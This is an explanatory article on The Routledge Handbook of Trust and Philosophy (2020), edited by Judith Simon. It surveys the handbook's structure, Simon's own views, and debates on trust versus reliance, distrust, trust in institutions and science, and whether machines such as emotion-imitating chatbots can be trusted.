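# The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy (2020), edited by Judith Simon

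## What is the handbook, and what did Judith Simon contribute to it?

*The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) is a collection of 31 essays about what trust is, whom people should trust, and how much of human knowledge depends on trusting others. Judith Simon, professor for ethics in information technologies at Universität Hamburg and a member of the German Ethics Council, edited it. Most of the contributors are philosophers, but some are sociologists, psychologists and computer scientists. Philosophers took up trust as a subject in its own right only in the last few decades, and most start by distinguishing trusting someone from merely relying on them.

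### Trust and reliance

A person who climbs a ladder relies on it to hold her weight. If she times a phone call for when a colleague is always at his desk, she relies on his habits. In both cases she assumes that a thing or a person will behave in a certain way. If she is wrong, she may be hurt or annoyed, but neither the ladder nor the colleague has wronged her. If she instead tells the colleague a secret and he passes it round the office, she has a complaint against him, and we would naturally say that he betrayed her.

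In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier gave this contrast the form that later philosophers adopted. She thought moral philosophers had kept "a strange silence" on trust. Locke had looked at trust in governments, and Aquinas at faith and hope, but she found no general account of whom to trust, in what way and why.

Her main example is food. Suppose that someone has poisoned goods on the shelves of the local shop. The customers may have no choice but to go on buying there, and they can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier wrote. What the customers have lost is reliance on other people's good will towards them, and that, for Baier, is what trust is. Reliance on someone's habits, or on their fear, or on any other motive compatible with ill will,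 falls short of it. Comedians, advertisers and blackmailers all depend on how other people will react, and this does not amount to trusting them. (The two attitudes often mix. A customer may rely on the shopkeeper's greed and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.)

The betrayal test comes from Baier's remark about Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had only been relying on his routine. So one way to tell whether an attitude is trust is to ask what response would be fitting if the other party failed.

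Anyone who depends on another's good will is exposed to its limits, so Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She then refined this into a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion over how to look after it. Good will alone is not enough for B to deserve A's trust, because B must also stay within what A entrusted. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her motives, because nobody entrusted her with the decoration.

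Later writers have tended to make Baier's test stricter than she did. Rowland Stout points out in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* that she described the trusting as "betrayed, or at least let down", and that most of the literature has dropped the second half. Stout says that a climber whose partner lets go of the rope does not feel betrayed while falling. A journal editor whose author misses an agreed deadline may be annoyed or resentful, but no more. If the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, however, the editor may well feel betrayed, because their joint enterprise called for some loyalty. These examples are persuasive, but they do little to undermine the test. It still distinguishes trusting a colleague from relying on a ladder, since only the colleague can let us down rather than merely disappoint us. The usual talk of betrayal is also harmless if the word is stretched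 to cover the milder cases.

Trustworthiness is the quality in a person or organization that makes trust in them well placed. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, since people sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest people. Trust isn't always good either, and Baier noted that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on it as much as justice and fellowship do. Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, reports that most philosophers now treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what that factor is. Baier proposed good will, and the handbook's contributors propose others.

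### The book and its plan

Simon's handbook came out on 8 June 2020 in the series Routledge Handbooks in Philosophy. It has 433 numbered pages and 31 chapters, all of them new, each with its own bibliography and cross-references to other chapters. The chapters are short, from nine to sixteen pages. Each gives an overview of a debate and usually the author's own position, but seldom a full defence of that position.

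Maria Baghramian wrote the foreword, which is at most three pages long. She and two of the contributors, Onora O'Neill and Gloria Origgi, belong to the team of PERITIA, a European research project on trust in experts. Simon sat on the project's advisory board.

Part I, "What is Trust?", has 17 chapters and takes up 214 pages, more than the other two parts together. After O'Neill's opening chapter, "Questioning Trust", nearly every title pairs trust with a related idea. Naomi Scheman writes on trustworthiness, Jason D'Cruz on distrust (a negative attitude, not just the absence of trust) and Sanford Goldberg on reliance. Arnon Keren, Edward Hinchman and Bernd Lahno write on belief, the will and emotion, the obvious candidates for the kind of mental state trust is. Other chapters deal with the social standing of the people involved. José Medina writes on epistemic injustice, the wrong people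 suffer when, for instance, prejudice makes others less willing to believe them, Benjamin McMyler on authority and Origgi on reputation. The remaining philosophical chapters are Karen Frost-Arnold's on epistemic responsibility, Klemens Kappel's on disagreement and Susan Dimock's on cooperation.

The last four chapters of Part I present approaches from outside philosophy. Andreas Tutić and Thomas Voss cover game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Karen Cook and Jessica Santana write on sociology, Fabrice Clément on psychology, and Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone on cognitive science. Simon put these chapters in the part on what trust is, rather than in an appendix on applications, so their answers compete with the philosophers'.

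Part II, "Whom to Trust?", is much shorter, with seven chapters in 97 pages. It moves outwards from the individual, starting with Richard Foley on trust in oneself and Nancy Nyquist Potter on trust between persons. The next three chapters cover institutions and governance (Mark Alfano and Nicole Huijts), law (Triantafyllos Gkouvas and Patricia Mindus) and the economy (Marc Cohen). The last two are about machines. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf write about artificial agents, which are software systems or robots that act with some independence from their makers and users, and John Sullins writes about robots in particular.

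Part III, "Trust in Knowledge, Science and Technology", also has seven chapters, in 94 pages. Paul Faulkner opens it with a chapter on testimony (philosophers' word for anything one person tells another) as a source of knowledge. Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman then discuss how people divide the work of finding things out. Kristina Rolin writes about science, and Philip Nickel and Lily Frank write about medicine. The last three chapters are about particular technologies. Franck Meijboom covers food biotechnology, and John Weckert and Sadjad Soltanzadeh cover nanotechnology. In *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, Charles Ess (2020) discusses life online, starting from the vulnerability of embodied human beings and their dependence on one another.

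The book had a different plan at first. An early announcement of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2019), still on the index PhilPapers, gives the number of essays as "XX" and describes four sections, each with its own short introduction. The first was to cover foundational and conceptual issues, the second when trust is warranted, the third the epistemology of trust (its relation to knowledge and justified belief), and the fourth science and technology. The published book has one general introduction, by Simon, and no introductions to the individual parts.

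The first and fourth of the planned sections survive more or less as Parts I and III. The middle of the book changed more. The planned section "When is trust warranted?" was about the conditions that trust has to meet, whoever receives it, whereas "Whom to Trust?" sorts the material by recipient. Readers now have to gather those conditions from chapters throughout the volume. The epistemology of trust also lost its separate section. Its topics, such as belief, disagreement, epistemic responsibility and epistemic injustice, are now in Part I, and testimony opens Part III. This partly explains why Part I is so long. It also means that questions about knowledge come up early in the book, as part of what trust is, rather than in a section for specialists.

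### Simon's introduction and her own view of trust

Simon wrote the introduction, which comes before Part I begins on page 15, but none of the 31 numbered chapters. As editor, she shaped the rest of the book by choosing and ordering its subjects, but the views on trust in each chapter are its author's. She has developed her own position in papers written before and after the handbook.

In 2010, writing about the Web, Simon argued that trust and knowledge are entangled. People know a great deal only because others have told them, so knowledge needs trust. But people also use what they already know about the source and the subject to decide where to place trust and when to withdraw it. Some philosophers had replied to arguments of this kind that a layperson can do without trusting experts, because she can check an expert's track record or ask other experts. Simon agreed that such checks are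 possible and often useful. But she argued that they make trust more rational without replacing it, because they also depend on trust, either in the second expert or in whoever supplied the evidence about the first.

Simon therefore argued that if people trust by default but should stay alert to insincerity and dishonesty, they need to be able to inspect the content of what they read, its sources and the processes behind it. She thought this was hard on the Web because the sources are often strangers and sometimes not human, as when an algorithm ranks search results.

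By 2015 Simon was asking who is responsible when people, software and companies produce knowledge together. In *Lessening the Burden of Individualized Responsibility in the Socio-technical World*, she and Shklovski begin by observing that people now come to know things in complex, distributed and changing environments of people and technology. Writing alone that year, Simon separated the question of what it takes for an individual to know responsibly from the question of how to design and govern systems so that individuals can. A responsible knower, in her account, accepts challenges to what she claims to know, offers evidence for it and revises it when new evidence comes in. Some environments make this easy, while others make it nearly impossible. Someone whose search results depend on a hidden profile of her cannot tell what she has not seen, so urging her to be more careful will not help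 much. Simon concluded that policy is needed as well as individual effort.

In the same essay, Simon distinguished accountability from responsibility, which matters for trust in machines. Following Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, she counted anything interactive, autonomous and adaptable as an agent, whether or not it has intentions. Such an agent can be accountable for what it brings about, but she held that responsibility also requires intentions. A driverless car may therefore be accountable for a crash it causes, but it cannot be responsible. She applied this only to the artefact in isolation, and left open the possibility of holding a compound of people and technology responsible.

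Her later work on trust fits this closely. In *Trusting the Corona-Warn-App* (2021), Simon and Gernot Rieder examined the public debate in Germany over developing the country's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. They argued that trust is desirable and justified only when the trusted party is trustworthy. They added that trust and trustworthiness come in degrees, and that both have an epistemic and a moral side (roughly, whether someone knows what they are doing and whether they mean well). From this they inferred that the proper object of trust is what they call a socio-technical assemblage of humans and artefacts, rather than a technology.

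The inference seems to depend on the premise from 2015. If trust has a moral side, its object must be able to bear moral duties, and an app by itself cannot. Simon's earlier essay suggests why she and Rieder did not simply direct trust at the developers and officials, who do have duties. People encounter technologies, companies and organisations as compounds and usually cannot separate their parts. A user of the app, for example, has no separate dealings with its programmers. It is less clear whether this makes the compound itself something one can trust, or only makes it hard to say which people in it one is trusting.

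This view is in some tension with the structure of the handbook, which places robots and artificial agents next to persons and institutions under "Whom to Trust?". That heading is a question, though, and doesn't commit Simon to an answer. She had also written in 2010 of trust placed in algorithms, and in 2015 she listed technologies among the things people trust. She may have changed her mind, but it is at least as likely that she was describing what people do trust in the earlier remarks and what they have reason to trust in the later ones.

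In *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI*, Rieder, Simon and Wong (2021) examined the European policy goal of "trustworthy AI". An expert group set up by the European Commission had issued ethics guidelines for it, which some people welcomed as a step towards governing AI and others dismissed as a distraction from real regulation. They compared the idea of trustworthy AI with philosophical accounts of trust and trustworthiness, discussed the epistemic obstacles and moral requirements that stand in the way of achieving it, and argued for a "trustworthy AI culture" that protects foundational values. The term "culture" fits Simon's other work because it draws attention to the people and practices around a system as well as the system itself.

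Politi (2022), who reviewed the volume that contains their chapter, sees the difficulty differently. In *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, he accepts the usual contrast that people can betray us while tools can only disappoint us. But he finds "reliable" too weak a word for AI, because AI systems play a growing part in human reasoning and decisions, and people want them to be just and to some extent explainable as well as accurate. He therefore thinks designers should make these systems as trustworthy as possible. On Simon's view, the same demands for justice and explanation are legitimate, but the people who build, run and oversee the systems have the duty to meet them.

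## How do its authors separate trust from reliance, in people and in institutions?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod cites Sanford Goldberg's chapter "Trust and Reliance" (2020) for the majority view that trust is reliance plus something more, and for the point that a person can rely on something happening while doubting that it will, as long as she plans as if it will. Adding confidence to reliance doesn't produce trust either, since someone can be quite sure that the ice will hold even though the ice can't betray her.

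Philosophers have looked to the trustee's motives for what separates trust from reliance. Baier proposed good will, but McLeod reports that we seem to trust strangers without assuming they have any toward us. Russell Hardin proposed self-interest, arguing that a trustworthy person looks after your interests because she wants to keep the relationship going. McLeod replies with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants them around to daydream about. He may be entirely reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

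### Hawley's commitment account

In *Trust and Distrust*, Jason D'Cruz (2020) focuses on Katherine Hawley's proposal, which separates trust from reliance without appealing to motives. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities, and you plan on eating her leftovers. One day she eats everything. You may be disappointed, but she owes you no apology. According to Hawley, this is because she never had a commitment to feed you.

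On Hawley's account, you trust a colleague to do something if you believe she is committed to doing it and you rely on her to do it. You distrust her if you believe she is committed to doing it but do not rely on her to do it. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and some come with a job. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. For example, Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be offensive to say that she distrusts them about it.

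The commitment account's main attraction is that it covers distrust as well as trust. We often distrust people who are merely careless, but if trusting people meant relying on their good will, distrusting them ought to involve expecting ill will. Kelsall (2024) also favours a commitment account but denies that trust is a form of reliance.

D'Cruz tests Hawley's definitions on three cases, starting with a confidence trickster (originally Richard Holton's example). The trickster tells you that a payment of $1,000 will release your million-dollar inheritance, and he relies on you to pay. He does not trust you, and it would be ridiculous for him to feel betrayed if you saw through the scheme. Nor does he distrust you if he begins to suspect you will back out and stops counting on the money. D'Cruz thinks Hawley has a good reply, which is that you have no genuine commitment to pay and only think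 you do. The trickster is exploiting your mistake, so he lacks the belief about your commitment that both of her definitions require.

The second case is about competence. Your nephew, who has just earned his law degree, urges you to let him represent you in a difficult court case. You are sure of his dedication, but you turn him down because he is too inexperienced. D'Cruz thinks that whether you distrust him depends on the details. Distrust seems right if you suspect that he is using you to launch his practice, or if you think he is flouting a professional duty to know his limits. But in both versions you may have no doubt about his commitment, so D'Cruz concludes that the theory needs more work on competence.

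Hawley can say more in reply than D'Cruz suggests. She uses "commitment" to mean something a person has taken on, not dedication. The nephew has arguably not taken on your case until you accept his offer. But he already has a lawyer's duties, and Hawley thinks being trustworthy includes avoiding commitments one is not competent to fulfil. Distrust seems right only in the versions of the example where you suspect him of neglecting such a duty.

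D'Cruz's example of a financier is a harder case for Hawley's definition of distrust. The financier buys insurance that pays out if certain borrowers default. He correctly believes that they have a commitment to repay, and he does not rely on them to do so. He therefore meets both conditions of the definition, but it seems odd to say that he distrusts people whose default would make him money. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to someone as a threat. If so, Hawley's definition needs a further condition.

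McLeod also reports a case from Andrew Kirton that challenges the definition of trust. After his ship sank, a navy veteran struggled in the water with other enlisted men while the officers sat in lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they kept it. One could answer that the rescuers also had a commitment to the men in most danger, but this stretches "commitment" towards meaning whatever a person ought to do.

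### Between trust and distrust

D'Cruz calls trust and distrust contraries rather than contradictories, because you cannot both trust and distrust someone about the same matter, but you can do neither. For example, he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners. People sometimes prefer to be neither trusted nor distrusted. Someone who enjoys bringing snacks to faculty meetings may not want her colleagues to count on her for them, but she would not want them to think her untrustworthy about it either.

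Paul Faulkner objects that the middle position between trust and distrust only appears if we think of trust as a three-place relation, as in "X trusts Y to do something", where trust may be absent simply because X isn't relying on Y. But trust can also be a background attitude towards a person, and Faulkner holds that when we can no longer take someone's conduct for granted, we distrust them. D'Cruz answers that, because of the words "no longer", this describes at most what happens when trust breaks down. People who never had enough evidence to trust may still be neutral. Even lost trust need not turn into distrust. If you learn that a person with an excellent record had no feasible alternative to being reliable, you lose your old reason for trusting her but gain no reason to think badly of her.

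Faulkner is nevertheless right that distrust is hard to confine to a single task. You may distrust an electrician's offer to rewire your house because you suspect that he doesn't know the limits of his competence. You then have reason to doubt his offer to do the plumbing too. If you think he makes such offers because he doesn't care what happens to you, your distrust will spread further. D'Cruz therefore suggests that distrust covers a domain, which may be wide, rather than a single task.

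Distrust tends to spread, which makes mistaken distrust harmful. D'Cruz draws on Karen Jones, who notes that distrust can pass from one person to a whole group, and can persist in someone who sincerely believes the other person is trustworthy. It can also confirm itself, because people who find that nothing they do will win trust have less incentive to deserve it. People who are wrongly distrusted have few good ways to respond. A shopper who makes a show of zipping up her bag at the door may only look more suspicious, since con artists also try to seem honest.

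### Is trust a belief?

Hawley's definition includes a belief that the trustee has a commitment, but not a belief that the trustee will meet it. Philosophers call a view of trust "doxastic" if it includes that second belief or a belief that the trustee is trustworthy. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner (2020) approaches the dispute by asking what justifies us in believing what others tell us.

On a reductive theory, a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker's statement only if her other beliefs make it likely to be true. Non-reductive theorists hold that she is entitled to believe it unless something counts against it, and reliabilists ask whether forming beliefs from what speakers say is reliable. Faulkner argues that only the assurance theory gives a real role to the kind of trust that someone can betray.

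According to the assurance theory, a speaker's word can give a hearer two kinds of reason for belief. She can treat it as evidence, like a thermometer reading, though the speaker may resent this, or she can believe him on his authority. Faulkner explains the difference with an example from Paul Grice. Mr X would learn something from a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X even if he found it by accident. He would learn the same thing from a drawing of the scene only if he worked out what the person who drew it wanted him to believe, and took that intention as a reason to believe it. Richard Moran adds that a speaker's intention counts as a reason because, when he tells a hearer something, he takes responsibility for her believing the truth.

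But liars also appear to take responsibility for what they say. The hearer therefore seems to need either evidence that this speaker is honest, as in the reductive theory, or a general right to disregard the possibility of lying, as in the non-reductive theory. Faulkner replies that a hearer who trusts the speaker will see the statement as the genuine assurance it appears to be. Faulkner then has to explain why trusting the speaker makes it reasonable to believe the statement.

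On a doxastic view, trusting a speaker includes believing that he is telling the truth, and that belief supports believing what he says. But the belief about the speaker needs support too. If the support is evidence, the theory becomes reductive again. Some defenders say instead that the belief rests on the speaker's own assurance. Faulkner objects that the belief was supposed to explain why it is reasonable to take the assurance as genuine, so it cannot rest on that same assurance.

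Faulkner therefore leans towards a non-doxastic view of trust. A hearer who trusts a speaker is optimistic about his motives and competence. She expects him to treat her reliance as a reason to tell the truth, and presumes that he will. This presumption is not a belief, and it can survive some contrary evidence. Faulkner says that if the speaker is lying, the hearer's resulting belief is reasonable but unjustified.

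Faulkner acknowledges that examples do not settle whether trust requires belief. In one, drama students fall backwards and count on their classmates to catch them. They seem able to decide to trust, though nobody can simply decide to believe. Pamela Hieronymi replies that students who are not convinced they will be caught are only entrusting their safety to their classmates. She also describes a friend accused of a crime who asks you to trust her when she says she is innocent. The friend wants you to believe her, not merely rely on her word. Faulkner agrees that trusting her must lead to believing her. But he thinks you could trust her even when the evidence points to her guilt, which is hard to explain if trust requires a belief based on evidence.

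Faulkner's circularity objection is strong against those who base the belief in trustworthiness on the assurance itself. His own alternative also has a weakness, because the presumption ultimately rests on an optimistic outlook, which better explains why people accept what others tell them than why they should. McLeod worries that a theory of this kind requires too little scrutiny of our own trust in societies where stereotypes affect it.

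Arnon Keren defends the doxastic side in his chapter "Trust and Belief" (2020) and in an earlier paper, *Trust and Belief: A Preemptive-Reasons Account* (2014). McLeod describes his view as "impurely doxastic" because he holds that trust combines a belief in someone's trustworthiness with a response to reasons against taking precautions. A person who trusts her business partner does not go through his accounts, because trusting him gives her a reason not to. This would explain why trust resists contrary evidence, while still treating trust as a belief. It also explains why we can't trust people we believe to be untrustworthy. Keren also points out that a doxastic view may have difficulty accounting for the value of trust, a problem Patrizio takes up in *Trust's Meno problem* (2023).

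McLeod cites Bernd Lahno's chapter, "Trust and Emotion" (2020), for the rival view that trust is like an emotion. Anger at your mother draws your attention to whatever justifies the anger, and trust in her draws it to signs that she deserves trust. Lahno also connects trust with an expectation of shared values or norms. Both he and Keren can explain why trusting people overlook bad signs, so this tendency doesn't favor either view.

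### Companies and regulators

McLeod says most philosophers would call an attitude toward an institution trust only if it shared important features with trust between people. In *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, Mark Alfano and Nicole Huijts (2020) start from a definition of trustworthiness that Jones gave for people. One party is trustworthy to another in some domain if she is competent in it and would treat the other's counting on her as a compelling reason to act as expected. Trustworthiness is thus a relation between a trustor, a trustee and a domain, so the same institution can be trustworthy to some people and not to others.

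In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones explains why we need the idea of trustworthiness as well as reliability. We can build embankments against a river, but the river cannot anticipate what we will do. Dogs can anticipate one another's behaviour, while human beings can also recognise that someone else's plans depend on them and respond directly to that fact.

Jones also describes "rich" trustworthiness, which includes being willing and able to signal what others can count on you for. Without such signals, people have to guess whom to trust, and trustworthy people miss out on the credit and resources that trust brings. Alfano and Huijts extend this idea from two parties to everyone an institution deals with, which they call global rich trustworthiness. It comes in degrees, since nobody can be trustworthy to everyone about everything.

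Alfano and Huijts apply the model to technology companies and the public bodies that oversee them, mostly in energy projects such as wind farms, power lines and carbon storage. In a preprint, *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, they say they chose this field partly because it has a large research literature and partly because trust and technological development can reinforce each other. People who trust those responsible for a technology generally see more benefits and fewer risks in it, while distrust tends to lead to opposition. Alfano and Huijts conclude that companies and regulators have practical and moral reasons both to be trustworthy and to appear so. The practical reasons are stronger for appearing trustworthy, because if people are unlikely to see through a pretence, only the moral reasons support being trustworthy.

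The competence part of a definition made for persons applies easily to a company. Responsiveness is harder to apply, and Alfano and Huijts do not discuss what it means for a corporation, as opposed to its managers, to treat something as a reason. They say that people become responsive to one another through good will, concern for reputation and solidarity, helped by short chains of acquaintance. A regulator can care about its reputation, though it cannot feel solidarity with everyone it protects. But a company that behaves well only to protect its reputation resembles Baier's shopkeeper, whose concern for profits gave customers grounds for reliance but not for trust. Hawley's account is easier to apply to institutions, because companies and regulators plainly have commitments and she does not ask why they keep them.

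Onora O'Neill, who wrote the handbook's opening chapter, also leaves good will out of her test of trustworthiness. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she calls the aim of having more trust "a stupid aim". She argues that trust is well placed when we direct it at matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest, and that sensible people also want to place their mistrust where it is deserved. On this view, trust has value only when it goes to the trustworthy. A possible exception is "therapeutic" trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car in the hope of making him more responsible. But D'Cruz asks what right we have to be brave on behalf of people in more precarious positions. That worry is stronger when the trusted party is a company whose mistakes would harm its neighbours.

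Alfano and Huijts likewise want to fine-tune trust rather than maximise it. They recommend three policies, which they call voice, response and diversity. Voice means giving the people affected a real say in decisions. In experiments on carbon storage, Terwel and colleagues found that respondents trusted decision-makers more when both industry and environmental groups could give their views than when neither could. Letting only one side speak did not help, even when people trusted that side. Response means giving honest and timely information about what worries the public, not only about what managers think the public should know. Simply professing good intentions can backfire. Terwel and colleagues found that people trusted companies less when the companies gave environmental arguments for carbon storage than when their arguments fitted their presumed motives.

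Diversity means having different kinds of people in an institution, especially at the top, so that outsiders can find someone there who shares their concerns. Surveys link perceived similarity with trust. Alfano and Huijts say this is more than a bias, since people like you are likely to know more about your problems. But one of their examples suggests that bias plays a part. Readers trusted a journalist's information about genetically modified apples more when they shared the journalist's attitude to a voice-controlled cash machine, although sharing that attitude gives little reason to think the journalist knows about apples.

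Distrust can be reasonable when institutions neglect these policies. In a contested Dutch carbon storage project, critics claimed that a professor's unfavourable report had been kept out of the decision-making. Residents' fears about real risks were dismissed as emotional and irrational, and information that addressed the public's concerns and had the backing of several parties came late. Residents near a new Dutch power line said they had been given a false sense of influence.

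Reform may not be enough for an institution that has earned such distrust, because people will be suspicious even of its good behaviour. Alfano and Huijts suggest bringing in partners whom the public trusts more. These partners risk their own reputations by vouching for a former offender, so they have an incentive to do it only with good reason. In a survey about a hypothetical carbon storage project, Huijts and colleagues found that trust in government had a much larger effect on overall trust in those involved than trust in industry did. Government oversight might therefore make up for low trust in a company, if people trust the government.

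## Do its authors think that science and machines can be trusted?

The handbook's chapters on science assume that people can trust scientists, and examine what makes that trust reasonable. The contributors disagree about whether people can trust machines at all.

### Trust among scientists

Miller and Freiman (2020), in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, start from an argument that John Hardwig published in 1985. Hardwig had beliefs about the causes of lung cancer and of inflation that most people would call knowledge, but he had got them from experts and the media and had little or no evidence for them himself. He lacked the training to assess the evidence, and even with it he would not have lived long enough to collect it all. Scientists rely on one another in much the same way, because they lack the time and the specialist knowledge to check most of their colleagues' work.

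Hardwig rejected the usual assumption that people who know something must have their own evidence for it. He thought that when no single scientist has all the evidence for a result, either the scientific community knows it and none of its members does, or individuals can know it without having all the evidence. On both options, trust is as basic to knowledge as evidence is.

Several philosophers have replied that people usually have indirect evidence about their sources, and Simon considered much the same reply in 2010. Boaz Miller answered them in 2015 with a pair of cases. In the first, a scientist accepts a discovery claim from a colleague whose evidence is sound. In the second, everything looks the same to the scientist, but the colleague's evidence is defective. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first case, although he knows the same things about his colleague in both. Miller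 infers that the colleague, not the scientist, has the evidence that justifies the scientist's belief.

This inference is open to doubt. You can learn the time from a working clock but not from a stopped one that happens to be right, even though your evidence is the same in both cases. Nobody would conclude from this that the working clock possesses your justification. Miller's cases do show that a scientist's knowledge depends on how good his colleague's evidence is. That is weaker than Hardwig's claim, but it means scientists still have to decide whom to depend on.

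Miller and Freiman survey how scientists decide whom to trust. Susann Wagenknecht found that scientists on an interdisciplinary research team questioned their collaborators and judged them by how well they explained their work. They also considered prestige, such as a post at a famous institution. Gloria Origgi points out that nobody knows exactly how well such markers indicate reliability, or how much weight other people give them. According to Harry Collins, experimenters who doubt a published result come to trust it only after seeing for themselves that their peers have the unwritten skills needed to produce it.

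Blais tried to explain scientific honesty by self-interest. He modelled the exchange of results as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. If scientists reward colleagues who report truthfully and punish those who don't, honesty is in each scientist's interest. Karen Frost-Arnold objects that some exchanges happen only once, that some scientists cannot tell when a colleague has cheated them, and that graduate students lack the power to retaliate. Students trust their colleagues anyway, and Frost-Arnold thinks they are trusting in their colleagues' moral character. Character also matters when scientists share unpublished work, where the danger is theft rather than false reporting.

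In *Trust in Science*, Rolin (2020) argues that trust in scientists depends on both their character and their incentives. She agrees with Hardwig that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Peer reviewers, for example, look for original and well-argued papers but do not audit every stage of the research. Closer monitoring might backfire, because some scientists take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations. But good institutions make it more reasonable to trust the people in them. If a field has ways of catching fraud, responding to criticism and assessing its members fairly, a scientist can trust a stranger who works in it without investigating them from scratch.

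Trust is supposed to save people the work of checking the evidence. Rolin argues that it may save them no work if they must first collect evidence about a scientist's character and the institutions behind him. She therefore allows trust to rest sometimes on a default assumption. Scientists can judge a collaborator's competence by his track record, but their evidence of his honesty is always incomplete, so they largely assume he is honest unless something suggests otherwise.

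This default helps some people more than others. Rolin also discusses Naomi Scheman's argument that groups whom scientists have abused or excluded may not regard researchers as trustworthy, even if the researchers are honest and competent. That history gives them a reason for doubt that cancels the default, so the people whom scientists have treated worst have to do the most work to gather evidence.

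Citizens face a similar task when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman suggests they consider how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many experts take each side, what other experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Rolin finds problems with all of these. A quick debater may only be good at rhetoric, a large majority may consist of a guru's followers, and someone who can't judge the science can't easily tell when an expert was right. Elizabeth Anderson's advice seems more practical. She tells citizens to watch for experts who evade peer review, refuse to share data or keep repeating refuted claims. People can often notice at least the first two without understanding the science.

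Even honest and competent scientists have to make moral judgments, because no study rules out error. They must decide how much risk of a false alarm or a missed danger to accept, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Torsten Wilholt argues that each field settles this by convention, and that trustworthy researchers are those who follow it.

Miller and Freiman report a disagreement about whether scientists should also adjust their standard of proof when they talk to the public. Franco thinks they should. For example, if they judge the harm to babies who are not breastfed to be worse than the burden on mothers, they should announce the benefits of breastfeeding on weaker evidence than they would otherwise require. Stephen John would rather they explained the risks openly. John's policy looks safer for trust, because a mother who found out that scientists had lowered their standard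 of proof for her own good might reasonably discount their next announcement.

### From instruments to machines

Scientists also depend on equipment. Karin Knorr-Cetina studied particle physicists at CERN and argued that they trusted "the experiment", meaning the people, the apparatus and the process together. Ronald Giere objected that an experiment has no consciousness or intentions, so it cannot know the result. Miller and Freiman leave open both this dispute and whether anyone can trust an instrument rather than merely rely on it.

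According to what Miller and Freiman call the orthodox view, someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting the people who designed, built and maintain it. They have proposed a middle position, "quasi-trust", which is more than reliance but less than trust in the full moral sense. Miller and Isaac Record have argued that a responsible driver should sometimes doubt her satnav app.

### Ess's case against trusting machines

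Ess argues that we can rely on machines but not trust them. He begins with John Weckert's point that trust involves choice on both sides. You choose whether to trust someone, and she chooses whether to honour your trust. A ladder doesn't choose whether to hold you, so you can only rely on it.

Software can select between options, which makes it a more plausible candidate for trust than a ladder, so Ess needs a further premise. He says that choosing to trust takes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to judge which norms or principles apply in a particular situation. This judgment does not proceed by deduction or algorithm, so he thinks computers probably cannot fully reproduce it.

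He adds that trust between people is partly a matter of feeling, and that many doubt computers can be given real emotions. Ess also holds that trust depends on bodily presence, an idea he takes from the Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup, along with an emphasis on human vulnerability and dependence. Løgstrup held that our prejudices about other people normally break down when we meet them in person. Ess thinks software cannot meet us in this way because it has no body.

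Ess only outlines his reason for the premise about judgment and refers to his earlier papers for more. He supports the claims about emotion and consciousness mostly by citing other sceptics. He doesn't defend the premise that a trustee must be able to choose, but Weckert accepts it too.

Ess says that a machine can neither trust you nor honour your trust, because it cannot judge whether you are trustworthy. That may explain why it cannot trust you, but not why it cannot honour your trust, since a babysitter can look after your child faithfully without forming any view of your character. Baier's account of trust offers a better reason why honouring trust takes judgment, which is that the babysitter needs it to see how far her discretion extends.

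Ess first says that meeting in person is "often" needed to overcome prejudice, but later treats it as necessary for trust. If it were, scientists could not trust colleagues they had never met. Yet Ess himself cites a group of biologists, computer scientists and mathematicians who came to trust one another while working together online, with the help of shared visualisations.

Ess's charge of deception does not depend on the strict version. Engineers can build robots that nod, hold your gaze and sound concerned. John Sullins, who wrote the handbook's chapter on robots, argued in 2012 that such displays easily fool people into believing the machine has emotions and responding with their own. Ess calls using these signals to win trust "the height of deception". Since he denies that machines can choose to honor or betray our trust, the deception must be their makers' doing.

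Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, explains why people trust chatbots that imitate emotions. If your car breaks down on a deserted road, you are more likely to trust a stranger who sounds concerned than one who offers help in a monotone. This is sensible with human beings, because people who show compassion usually do care. Similarly, a friend who apologises for gossiping about you is more convincing if she seems to feel guilty. Chatbots can easily imitate both compassion and guilt. Masotti argues, without choosing between the main theories of trustworthiness, that most current systems fail all of them. They don't act for the right reasons, treat a user's reliance on them as a reason to act, or share the user's values.

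A user who knows she is talking to a program is not deceived about that, though her feelings may not match what she knows. In *Trusting Social Robots*, Sweeney thinks the pretence makes people able and willing to trust social robots but also threatens to undermine that trust.

### Pre-emptive policing

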